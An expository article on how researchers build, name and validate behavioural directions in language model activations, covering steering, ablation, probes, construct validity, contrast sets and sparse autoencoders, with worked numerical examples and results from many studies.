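# Interpreting and validating behavioural labels on directions in language model activations

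## What a behavioural label on a direction claims

A behavioural label is a name for the behaviour or internal state that a direction in a language model's activations supposedly represents, such as "reasoning depth", "uncertainty monitoring" or "exploration versus certainty". Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Some researchers use labelled directions to monitor a model while it works, and others push the activations along a direction to change what the model does. Both uses depend on the label being right. The procedures that produce directions do not establish this, because they yield only a list of numbers, and a person or another model then chooses the label.

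### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token its residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one token's stream at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

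Researchers look for behaviour in the residual stream because the model's components can pass information from layer to layer only through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. If an early layer computes something about whether a question has an answer, the result must pass through the stream to affect the reply.

An activation here is the vector of numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and none of them has a special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation changes the individual coordinates but preserves the angles and distances between activations. This is a good reason to label directions rather than single numbers.

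### Projection, steering and ablation

A direction is a vector whose length does not matter. By convention, researchers scale it to length one and write it as v. The projection of an activation h onto v measures how far h lies along that direction. It equals the dot product h·v, which is the sum of each number in h times the matching number in v. For example, if h = (2, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.

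Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle alone, dividing their dot product by both lengths. Here the dot product is 2, h has length 3 and v has length 1, so the cosine is 2/3. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so small cosines need careful interpretation. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, ignoring sign. A cosine of 0.12 is six times that, but the angle is still about 83 degrees.

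Two interventions change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h' = h + αv

With α = 3, the example vector becomes (3.8, 3.4, 2), and its projection rises from 2 to 5. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v

This turns the example into (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose projection is zero. The experiments in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) add a refusal direction to induce refusals and project it out to suppress them. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) warn in *In-Distribution Steering* that a small α may have no effect, while a large one can move activations outside their natural range and make the text collapse.

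The architecture does not guarantee that adding a vector v to an activation will change the output proportionately, because every later layer processes the altered activation non-linearly. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this argument and concludes that steering methods have to be justified by their empirical results.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The reason to expect a behaviour to have a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, some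 language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for features that are not directions.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named location and on a named dataset. They describe an experiment that shows how much the choice of feature matters. Neel Nanda and others studied a model trained on records of Othello games, using linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from activations). Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. The information about the board was available in linear form, but researchers had first looked for it under the wrong label. The hypothesis therefore gives researchers a reason to look for directions but doesn't support any particular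 label for them.

### Two measures of separation

Researchers usually start by checking how well a direction separates two groups of texts. Suppose three hedged answers have projections of 6, 4 and 2 on a direction, and three confident answers have projections of 3, 1 and −1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Here, the hedged answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a hedged and a confident answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

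Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The averages are 4 and 1 and the standard deviation in each group is 2, so d = 1.5. Unlike AUROC, d has no ceiling, so it can still differ between directions that all separate the groups perfectly. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) builds directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models and reports d values from 1.54 to 6.29. Neither d nor AUROC shows why the two groups differ.

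### Four claims under one name

Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over many hedged answers, subtracts the average over many confident answers, and calls the result the "uncertainty" direction. The researcher could mean any of four claims by this name, and different observations would refute each one. The same ambiguity arises when a direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without labelled examples.

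| Claim | What it means for the "uncertainty" direction | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The projection is higher when the model is less sure of its answer. | Among answers with the same wording and tone, guesses score no higher than answers the model reliably gets right. |
| Control | Adding the direction makes the model hedge more, and subtracting it makes the model hedge less. | Hedging changes no more than it does under random vectors of the same length, or changes only where the text itself breaks down. |
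| Use | The unaltered model relies on the direction when it asks for help. | After ablation, the model still asks for help on the same questions and just as often. |
| Specificity | The direction goes with uncertainty and not with politeness, topic or length. | With uncertainty held fixed, more polite wording raises the projection, or steering changes politeness as much as it changes hedging. |

The tracking claim is the easiest to support with bad evidence. The researcher's two groups differ in uncertainty, but they also differ in words such as "perhaps" and "I think", and a direction that responds only to those words would still separate the groups. It would also score high when the model copies someone else's cautious sentence, and low when the model states a wild guess without hedging. Steering along it may still make the model hedge, because it pushes the model towards words like "perhaps",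 so the researcher could control hedging without having a measure of uncertainty.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* that directions learned in one context often fail in another, such as a new prompt style or dataset. They give two possible causes. The direction may have picked up something that merely accompanied the concept in the original texts, or the model may encode the concept differently in the new ones. The direction's label is wrong in the first case and too broad in the second.

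A direction can also track a property without controlling the related behaviour. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. The model's activations separated the two perfectly from the fifth layer on, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when the researchers added the "this entity is fake" direction, computed as the difference between the two group averages, the model refused less and fabricated more. One would expect the opposite. Another direction that detected invented entities, which they built from the output weights for cautious opening words, cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

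Other experiments had similar results. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 on the steering measure, while an average of four probe directions scored 0.530. Another setting scored 0.276 on the raw measure even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops, which is why broken text counts against a claim of control in the table. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports on seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers correct more often. None worked consistently on new questions, although the tests were small.

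Clean separation is still a useful predictor of steering across many datasets. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared six models on 38 datasets and found a correlation of 0.76 between how cleanly two groups separate and how well the resulting direction steers. But separation leaves over 40% of the variation in steering unexplained, and the study measured steering only on multiple-choice answers, so separation cannot replace a steering test of the particular direction being labelled.

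The use claim is stronger than the control claim, because steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally depend on that direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its models move through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carries them to a tile worth plus or minus 15 points, sometimes after an announcement. The researchers computed a "valence" direction from good and bad outcomes. In Qwen3-4B, steering along it changed 3.8% of actions, against at most 1% for each of eight random directions, which gives the control claim some support. They then measured how differently the model acted after good and bad announcements. The difference was 0.313 with the direction in place and 0.303 with it removed, so the model hardly needed the direction to respond to the announcements, at least at the layer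 tested. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the information could have taken another route.

A model can also use a direction that doesn't track what its label names. For example, a model might use an "uncertainty" direction whenever it asks for help, even though the direction tracks only the length of the question. Ablating the direction would then reduce requests for help, as the use claim predicts, but the label would still be wrong.

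Specificity applies to each of the other three claims, and a high AUROC cannot establish it. Klein (2026) proves this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* by comparing two scores. Let T be 1 when an answer is uncertain and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 when the answer is polite and 0 otherwise. The first score is T, and the second is T + 0.5N. The second score is 1 or 1.5 for uncertain answers and 0 or 0.5 for the rest, so both scores rank every uncertain answer above every other answer and have an AUROC of 1. However, only the second score changes when politeness changes and uncertainty does not.

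The effect is large in real models. Klein trained readouts to score the sentiment about a restaurant's service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food usually agreed. For the readouts of Qwen2.5-7B that matched the best one in accuracy, reversing only the opinion of the food in a review moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training reviews, the shift for the most accurate readouts fell to between 2% and 28%.

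Interventions also have unintended effects. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the most effective of three methods scored 0.56 for the intended change on Llama 3.1 8B, but 21% of the correct answers about a third concept, which the edit should not have affected, became incorrect.

### What a name from psychology adds

If the researcher had called the direction "hedged versus flat answers", the label would predict little beyond the original data, only that new hedged answers should score higher than new flat ones. "Uncertainty" predicts much more. The projection should already be high before the model starts answering a question it tends to get wrong. It should fall when the user supplies the answer, behave the same way in Spanish and English, and stay low when the model writes lines for a nervous character. These predictions come from what people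 already mean by "uncertainty", not from the two groups of answers.

Psychologists have dealt with this problem since the 1950s. They call a quantity such as anxiety a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure a construct directly, the way one can measure height. A test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the formal assessment of construct validity to tests of things like personality. Two kinds of evidence matter most for directions. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not simply follow another construct, even one that often occurs alongside the target.

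Li and colleagues ran both tests on their "valence" direction. For the convergence test, they told the model its score change either as a signed number or as a sentence. A direction computed from the numeric reports had an AUROC of 0.670 on new numeric reports and 0.648 on verbal ones, so it did not depend much on the form of the message. The discriminant test checked whether an earlier announcement of the outcome affected the reading. It should not if the direction represents the outcome's value, as long as the model ends up knowing the same result. But a direction computed from announced outcomes had an AUROC of 0.830 on further announced outcomes and 0.580 on unannounced ones, although the model had received the same explicit report of its score in both cases. Replacing the earlier announcement in the transcript with its opposite reversed the average reading after the event.

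Li and colleagues conclude that the direction carries information related to value, but is not a pure reading of how good the outcome was. The result rules out that meaning of "valence" but is still compatible with others, including theories that treat expectation as part of the state. A researcher who had labelled the direction only "valence" could not have said which of these meanings the evidence supported.

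One possible source of convergent evidence for a label is the model's self-reports. For example, one can ask a model how happy it is and compare its rating with a "wellbeing" direction. Martorell and Bianchi tested this for their four concepts in eight models. Steering along a direction moved the model's rating of the same concept the expected way in 25 of 32 cases, but the rating was more closely associated with its own direction than with any of the other three in only 9. They attribute this mainly to the ratings rather than the directions, which passed separate checks. Either way, agreement with a rating adds little support to a label if the rating follows other concepts just as closely.

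### Consequences of a wrong label

A wrong label tends to make a monitor fail on the cases that matter most. If the "uncertainty" direction responds to hedging words, an alarm based on it will miss confidently worded mistakes, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch. A partly wrong label can also do damage. Klein examined readouts that distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies. On one model, 65 of them matched the accuracy of the best readout, but changing only the gender of the person described moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. An auditor who used such a score to study occupation would be partly measuring gender.

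Steering risks changing the outward sign of a state without changing the state itself. A developer who steers against "uncertainty" to make a model more decisive could remove the hedges that warn users an answer may be wrong, without making the answers any more accurate.

A mistaken label can also mislead people outside interpretability research, because words such as "pain" and "valence" bear on whether a model might deserve moral consideration. In the maze experiments, two runs could end in the same known loss and still give different projections because only one had included a forecast. Someone who took the projection as a measure of welfare would conclude that the model had fared better in one run than the other.

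## Building a direction from contrasting examples

Researchers usually build a labelled direction from a contrast set, two groups of texts that should differ only in one behaviour. They run both groups through the model, record the activations and compute a direction that separates them. The computation takes one line of code, but its result depends on how the researchers defined the behaviour, which examples they collected, and which tokens and layers they chose to read. Each of these choices can change what the direction represents without changing its label.

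Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) took all of these steps in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, for behaviours such as "backtracking", "uncertainty estimation" and "example testing". They used three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

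### Defining the behaviour

Venhoff and colleagues examined 100 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and listed six behaviours. They excluded two of these, restating the task and plain deduction, from the steering experiments because all language models do them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote 500 tasks, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The DeepSeek models worked on the tasks, and GPT-4o divided their traces into passages and labelled each one.

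The instructions given to GPT-4o define each behaviour in a single line. In backtracking, the model "decides to change its approach", and in uncertainty estimation it "is stating its own uncertainty". The second definition covers only what the model writes, so a passage qualifies if it sounds unsure, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong. In one published trace, GPT-4o gave this label to "Hmm, let's see." Examples chosen this way can support a label such as "voicing doubt", but shortening the name to "uncertainty" would add an unsupported claim about the model's internal state.

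Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, chose more cautious names, such as "state legal concern" and "express uncertainty or confusion". Their dataset contains the reasoning of four models in response to about 500 harmful prompts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled more than 50,000 sentences with up to three of 20 behaviours each. The researchers openly assume that what a model writes corresponds well enough to what happens inside it. The most important test for monitoring is whether the directions also detect a behaviour that the model does not put into words, and the researchers leave this for future work.

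Annotators also make mistakes, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge about GPT-4o. Random mistakes do limited harm. If a tenth of the "backtracking" passages are ordinary passages labelled by mistake, the average of that group moves a tenth of the way towards the ordinary average, so the difference between the two averages gets shorter but still points the same way. Systematic mistakes are worse because they change the direction itself. If GPT-4o labels every passage containing "Wait" as backtracking, the direction will partly represent the word "Wait".

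### Collecting the two groups

Venhoff and colleagues compared the passages for each behaviour with the average over their full dataset. The full dataset includes the behaviour, but this makes little difference. If a share p of the data shows the behaviour, the overall average is p times the average with the behaviour plus (1 − p) times the average without it. Subtracting the overall average from the average with the behaviour leaves (1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' averages, which is the same direction at a shorter length.

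More importantly, the comparison group contains everything else the model wrote. A model can only backtrack once it has an approach to abandon, so backtracking passages come after the opening of a trace. They may also be more common in hard tasks. The "backtracking" direction can therefore also reflect a passage's position in the trace and the difficulty of the task.

Matched pairs remove many of the unintended differences between contrasting examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, and only the letter of the answer differs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour and builds both halves of each pair from the same prompt and template.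 Its context prompts must also create a situation where the behaviour could appear without naming it, so that the model does not just react to a word such as "refuse".

For longer answers, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had the model write both halves of each pair. The model answered the same question twice, once with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) telling it to show the behaviour and once with a system prompt telling it to do the opposite. This produces natural text, but the model may exaggerate a behaviour when told to show it.

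A direction built from pairs can still combine several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split an "unsafe" direction, computed from very harmful and harmless answers, into parts. They matched each activation from the harmful group with the most similar one from the harmless group, subtracted the two, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. Some of the parts related to rejecting requests, which few people would expect from the label "unsafe". Removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

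The number of examples matters too. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early method that subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, and a successor that averages over many pairs. Braun compared directions built from small samples with one built from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.95 for most of 36 behaviours. Chacón Menke and colleagues had only 97 sentences for "self-correct", their rarest label apart from the catch-all "other". That may be too few, because free text probably varies more than multiple-choice answers. A stable direction can still have the wrong label. If every hedged answer in the contrast set is also polite, adding more such pairs only gives a more precise estimate of the mixture of hedging and politeness. The direction also depends on the prompts' wording. Braun built directions for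 the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, and the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

### Choosing tokens and layers

Each passage has one activation per token at each layer. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over a window of up to ten tokens, including the token just before the passage begins, to capture both the decision to backtrack and the backtracking itself. The resulting direction therefore mixes the two. If a passage opens with "Wait", the average also includes the activation for that word.

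Hundia and colleagues compared directions for the same five behaviours using activations averaged over all response tokens, taken from the last response token, or taken from the last prompt token. The choice sometimes made a large difference. For "survival instinct" in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the best steering score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.45 with the average, 0.47 with the last response token and 0.99 with the last prompt token. But at the last prompt token, the model has just read an instruction to show the behaviour, so a direction from that position may represent following the instruction rather than a tendency the model shows unprompted.

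Some errors at this step are purely technical. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) initially read activations at a fixed position, which often captured padding or the end-of-text marker. It fixed this by locating the closing bracket of the answer in each model's own format.

To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues computed a candidate vector u at every layer and estimated how much adding it would change the model's next-token prediction. Running the model again for every candidate would be expensive, so they used attribution patching, which approximates the change as

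ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂a

Here L measures the change in the output, and the gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes with each number in the activation a. They averaged the absolute values over all labelled passages, so a vector that pushes the model away from backtracking scores as high as one that pushes it towards backtracking. The method finds layers where the vector affects the next word, which may not be the layers where it best fits its label.

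With this procedure, they chose layer 12 for all four behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and layers 24 and 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They skipped the early layers of the Llama model because the vectors there closely resembled those of individual tokens. This was sensible because a direction from those layers would mostly have responded to particular words.

Other researchers choose the layer where the two groups are furthest apart. Hundia and colleagues measured this separation with the discriminability index d', the absolute value of Cohen's d for the projections. In tests on multiple-choice questions with three models, they tried the three layers with the highest d' and kept the one that steered best. This achieved a median of 97% of the improvement found by searching 22 layers, with 15 test runs instead of 110.

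A layer can contain information without being a good place to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied completions with a single correct token, such as the next item after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". In Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear network could recover the right token from layer 5 in 91% of cases. Applying the model's output weights directly to the activations recovered nothing before layer 18. Steering had no effect on these sequences at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. Choosing a layer by its steering effect may therefore favour layers near the output, where a direction is more likely to represent the words the model is about to write.

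### Computing the direction

The most common method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. A linear probe, usually a logistic regression, learns a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum predicts the group. These weights form the direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales this direction to length one and chooses its sign so that higher projections correspond to the concept. A third method uses the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. *Steering Awareness* (2025) computes it from the activations for a concept, centred on a baseline.

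These methods can give very different answers. Suppose that each activation has only two numbers and that hedged and confident answers differ on average by (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together:

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The difference of means is (1, 0). If both groups follow a normal distribution with this covariance Σ, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]] divided by 0.19, so the probe points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away from the difference of means.

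The probe separates the groups better because it cancels the variation that the two numbers share. Along (1, −0.9), the group means are still 1 apart, but the variance within each group is only 1 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 0.19. The first principal component of both groups, pooled in equal numbers, instead gives the two numbers weights of the same sign, because it follows the variation they share.

| Method | Direction | Angle from difference of means | Cohen's d | AUROC |
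|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Optimal linear probe | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| First principal component | (1, 0.87) | 41° on the other side | 0.5 | 0.65 |

A researcher could call all three directions "hedging" and point to the same data, even though the probe and the principal component are 83 degrees apart. Which direction best fits the label depends on whether the claim is about tracking hedging or steering it. The probe is the best of the three for tracking. The difference of means has an advantage for steering, because adding it moves the average confident activation exactly onto the average hedged one. Adding the probe direction would also lower the second number, which has the same average in both groups. If that number reflects answer length, steering with the probe could make answers shorter as well as more hedged.

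In real models the gap is often smaller. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic probes with differences of means in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the cosine between the two directions, averaged across layers, was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees, close to the angle in the invented example.

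When activations have more numbers than there are examples, a linear probe can separate almost any division of the examples into two groups. Braun found behaviours whose two groups overlapped along the difference of means but separated completely along a direction from linear discriminant analysis, which uses the same Σ⁻¹ formula. He had 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a linear classifier could probably have separated them just as well if they had been divided at random. A probe needs to be tested on new examples to find out whether it has learned anything about the behaviour.

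### Choosing the steering strength

To steer, a researcher must also choose the multiplier α. Researchers usually try several values on validation data, which is kept separate from both the contrast set and the final test set. Choosing α on the test examples would make the reported effect too large.

The score used for this choice can also be misleading, because a judge model may wrongly label the broken text that strong steering produces as "hallucination". Hundia and colleagues therefore accepted a strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses were reasonably fluent. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the strength, expression of a trait typically rose and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Across all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88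 for answers produced by simply prompting for the behaviour.

Venhoff and colleagues scaled each vector to the length of the average activation, and they don't report searching for the best strength. On 50 unseen tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty estimation and example testing, and subtracting them reduced these behaviours. In one example, they asked the largest model for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. When steered towards "adding knowledge", the model named all four suits and recalled the formula for combinations much earlier than it did without steering.

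The paper shows effect sizes only in a chart of the share of tokens with each behaviour, so readers cannot compare them precisely with other studies. It also doesn't compare the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. GPT-4o labelled both the original and the steered traces, so if it counts "Hmm" as uncertainty in the contrast set, it will also count the "Hmm"s that steering adds, and the steering will appear to succeed. The results support the claim that steering controls what GPT-4o labels as backtracking or uncertainty, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that these "reasoning mechanisms" correspond to linear directions.

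### Predicting whether a direction will steer

Testing every direction by steering is slow, so researchers have looked for signs in the contrast set that a direction will work. One possible sign is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall difference of means. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the mean is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but in the second case most of the change cancels out in the mean. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a neural network in particle physics, also notes this weakness of the difference of means.

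*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering works better when directional agreement is high and the two groups are well separated. Braun's thesis examines this in 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering made the intended answer less likely for roughly a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d' had larger effects and fewer reversals.

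Bhattarai and Alhanai confirmed the link in newer models, where directional agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.65 after they controlled for differences between datasets. They also built artificial activations around a known direction. The difference of means came closer to that direction when the groups were further apart relative to their spread, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This could explain the link, but the simulation assumes a single true direction, which may not exist for a behaviour such as backtracking.

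Bas and Novak, by contrast, found a correlation of only −0.045 between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours, which included personality traits, punctuation habits, and personas such as a pirate and Marie Curie. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, far below the correlations that Bhattarai and Alhanai found, so the small number of behaviours does not explain the difference.

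A more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Bas and Novak describe their measure of separation as the raw difference between the average activations, whereas d' divides that difference by the spread within the groups. A gap of 10 with a spread of 20 gives a d' of 0.5, while a gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives a d' of 4. Raw gaps also tend to be larger in small samples, because chance differences add to their length. Bas and Novak observed that the gap shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved. Elsewhere they describe the same measure as a difference in trait scores. If so, it would not measure the activations at all.

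They also measured success differently. Braun measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between two given answers, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered text, as judged by GPT-4.1, without subtracting the score of the unsteered model, so a trait the model already shows would score well even if steering did nothing. Some of their targets also require knowledge, not just a manner of speaking. Steering towards public figures scored 51.4, against 89.1 for asking the same model to play them, and separating the training examples cleanly is unlikely to close that gap.

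The difference between multiple-choice answers and free text probably matters less than it first appears. Hundia and colleagues found that d' still helps choose a layer for free text. When they averaged over response tokens, the single layer with the highest d' achieved a median of 89% of the best improvement. However, they compared layers for the same behaviour, which is easier than comparing 50 behaviours with different baselines and scoring instructions. Computing d' for Bas and Novak's behaviours and comparing it with the change from the unsteered model would be a more direct test.

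Even a direction that steers a model well towards or away from a behaviour, such as sycophancy, may be a poor guide to whether a given answer shows that behaviour. Hundia and colleagues fed steered answers back through the unsteered model and checked whether the sign of the projection matched the behaviour. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in multiple-choice tests was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with a high d' and close to 0 for the other two. In free text, agreement varied widely between behaviours, models and token positions.

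## Naming a direction that was found without a label

Researchers who use a contrast set start with a name, such as "hedging", and find a direction for it. They can also start with directions that an algorithm finds in a large collection of unlabelled activations, then work out what each one stands for. This can reveal behaviours that nobody thought to define in advance, but the name they give a direction depends on how they examined it and how they picked it from thousands of others.

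### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to convert its input into an internal code and then reconstruct the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code usually has many more numbers than the activation, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The reason for this design is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that language models represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so the concepts have to overlap.

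The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and this is usually what researchers name. If these directions have length one, a standard training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

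The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature costly.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the SAE could use the directions (1, 0) for hedging, (0, 1) for politeness and (0.6, 0.8) for polite hedging. It can reconstruct the activation perfectly as 3 units of hedging plus 4 of politeness, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 units of polite hedging. The second option has a lower penalty. If hedging and politeness usually occur together, the SAE may learn one feature for the mixture, just as a difference of means would. The loss also does not favour features that people can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

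The researchers also choose how many features there are. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the 4,096-number activations at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. About 85 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured 84.2% of the variance in the activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses only 5 to 50 features, to get a short list of basic reasoning steps. The number of features partly determines whether "uncertainty" gets its own feature, shares one with other concepts or is split across dozens.

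Principal components are an older alternative. Each one after the first follows the largest remaining variation at a right angle to all the earlier ones. The directions for behaviours such as hedging and politeness need not be at right angles, so a component can easily mix them. A component's sign is also arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same variation. Hiramatsu and colleagues compared their small SAE with singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, on the differences between medical and general answers. After their filter, the remaining names for the SAE all concerned medicine or research, while those for the decomposition included "Discussion of climate change".

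### Reading the texts that activate a feature

The most common way to name a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Šekrst and Geld recount that OpenAI researchers first automated this procedure in 2023, using a language model to name single neurons in GPT-2.

The texts that activate a feature most strongly show only part of its behaviour. Even if the top twenty all contain hesitation, the feature may not activate on most other hesitation, and its weaker activations may be unrelated to hesitation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) adds that such texts don't show what would change in the model without the feature.

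Another model can test a description by using it to predict how active the feature will be on new text, and the description is scored by how close the predictions are to the real activations. This exposes descriptions that fit only the original examples, but it does little to separate the right description from one that usually applies to the same text. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "perhaps". In a sample of 100 sentences, ten are hedged, and nine of these contain "perhaps". The description "expressions of uncertainty" is right about 99 sentences, and "the word 'perhaps'" is right about all 100. The scores would differ much more on sentences chosen to separate the two descriptions, such as "I may be wrong" or a dictionary entry for "perhaps".

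Even reasonable descriptions may not help explain behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's response. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the function's parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". The agent predicted no better with descriptions of the most active SAE features at chosen tokens than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

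### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

The logit lens names a direction by the words it promotes. It multiplies the direction v by the matrix W_U that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score, or logit, for every token:

token scores = norm(v) W_U

Here, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The highest-scoring tokens suggest a name. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng found "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another, they found "ex", "EX" and "exh", which are similar in spelling rather than meaning.

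Many features have no clear list of this kind. Liu and Deng counted a feature as readable if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings (the model's input vectors for them) and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were readable, with fewer in the middle layers than at either end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. The percentages depend on the cut-offs they chose, but the pattern across layers held when they varied the cut-offs.

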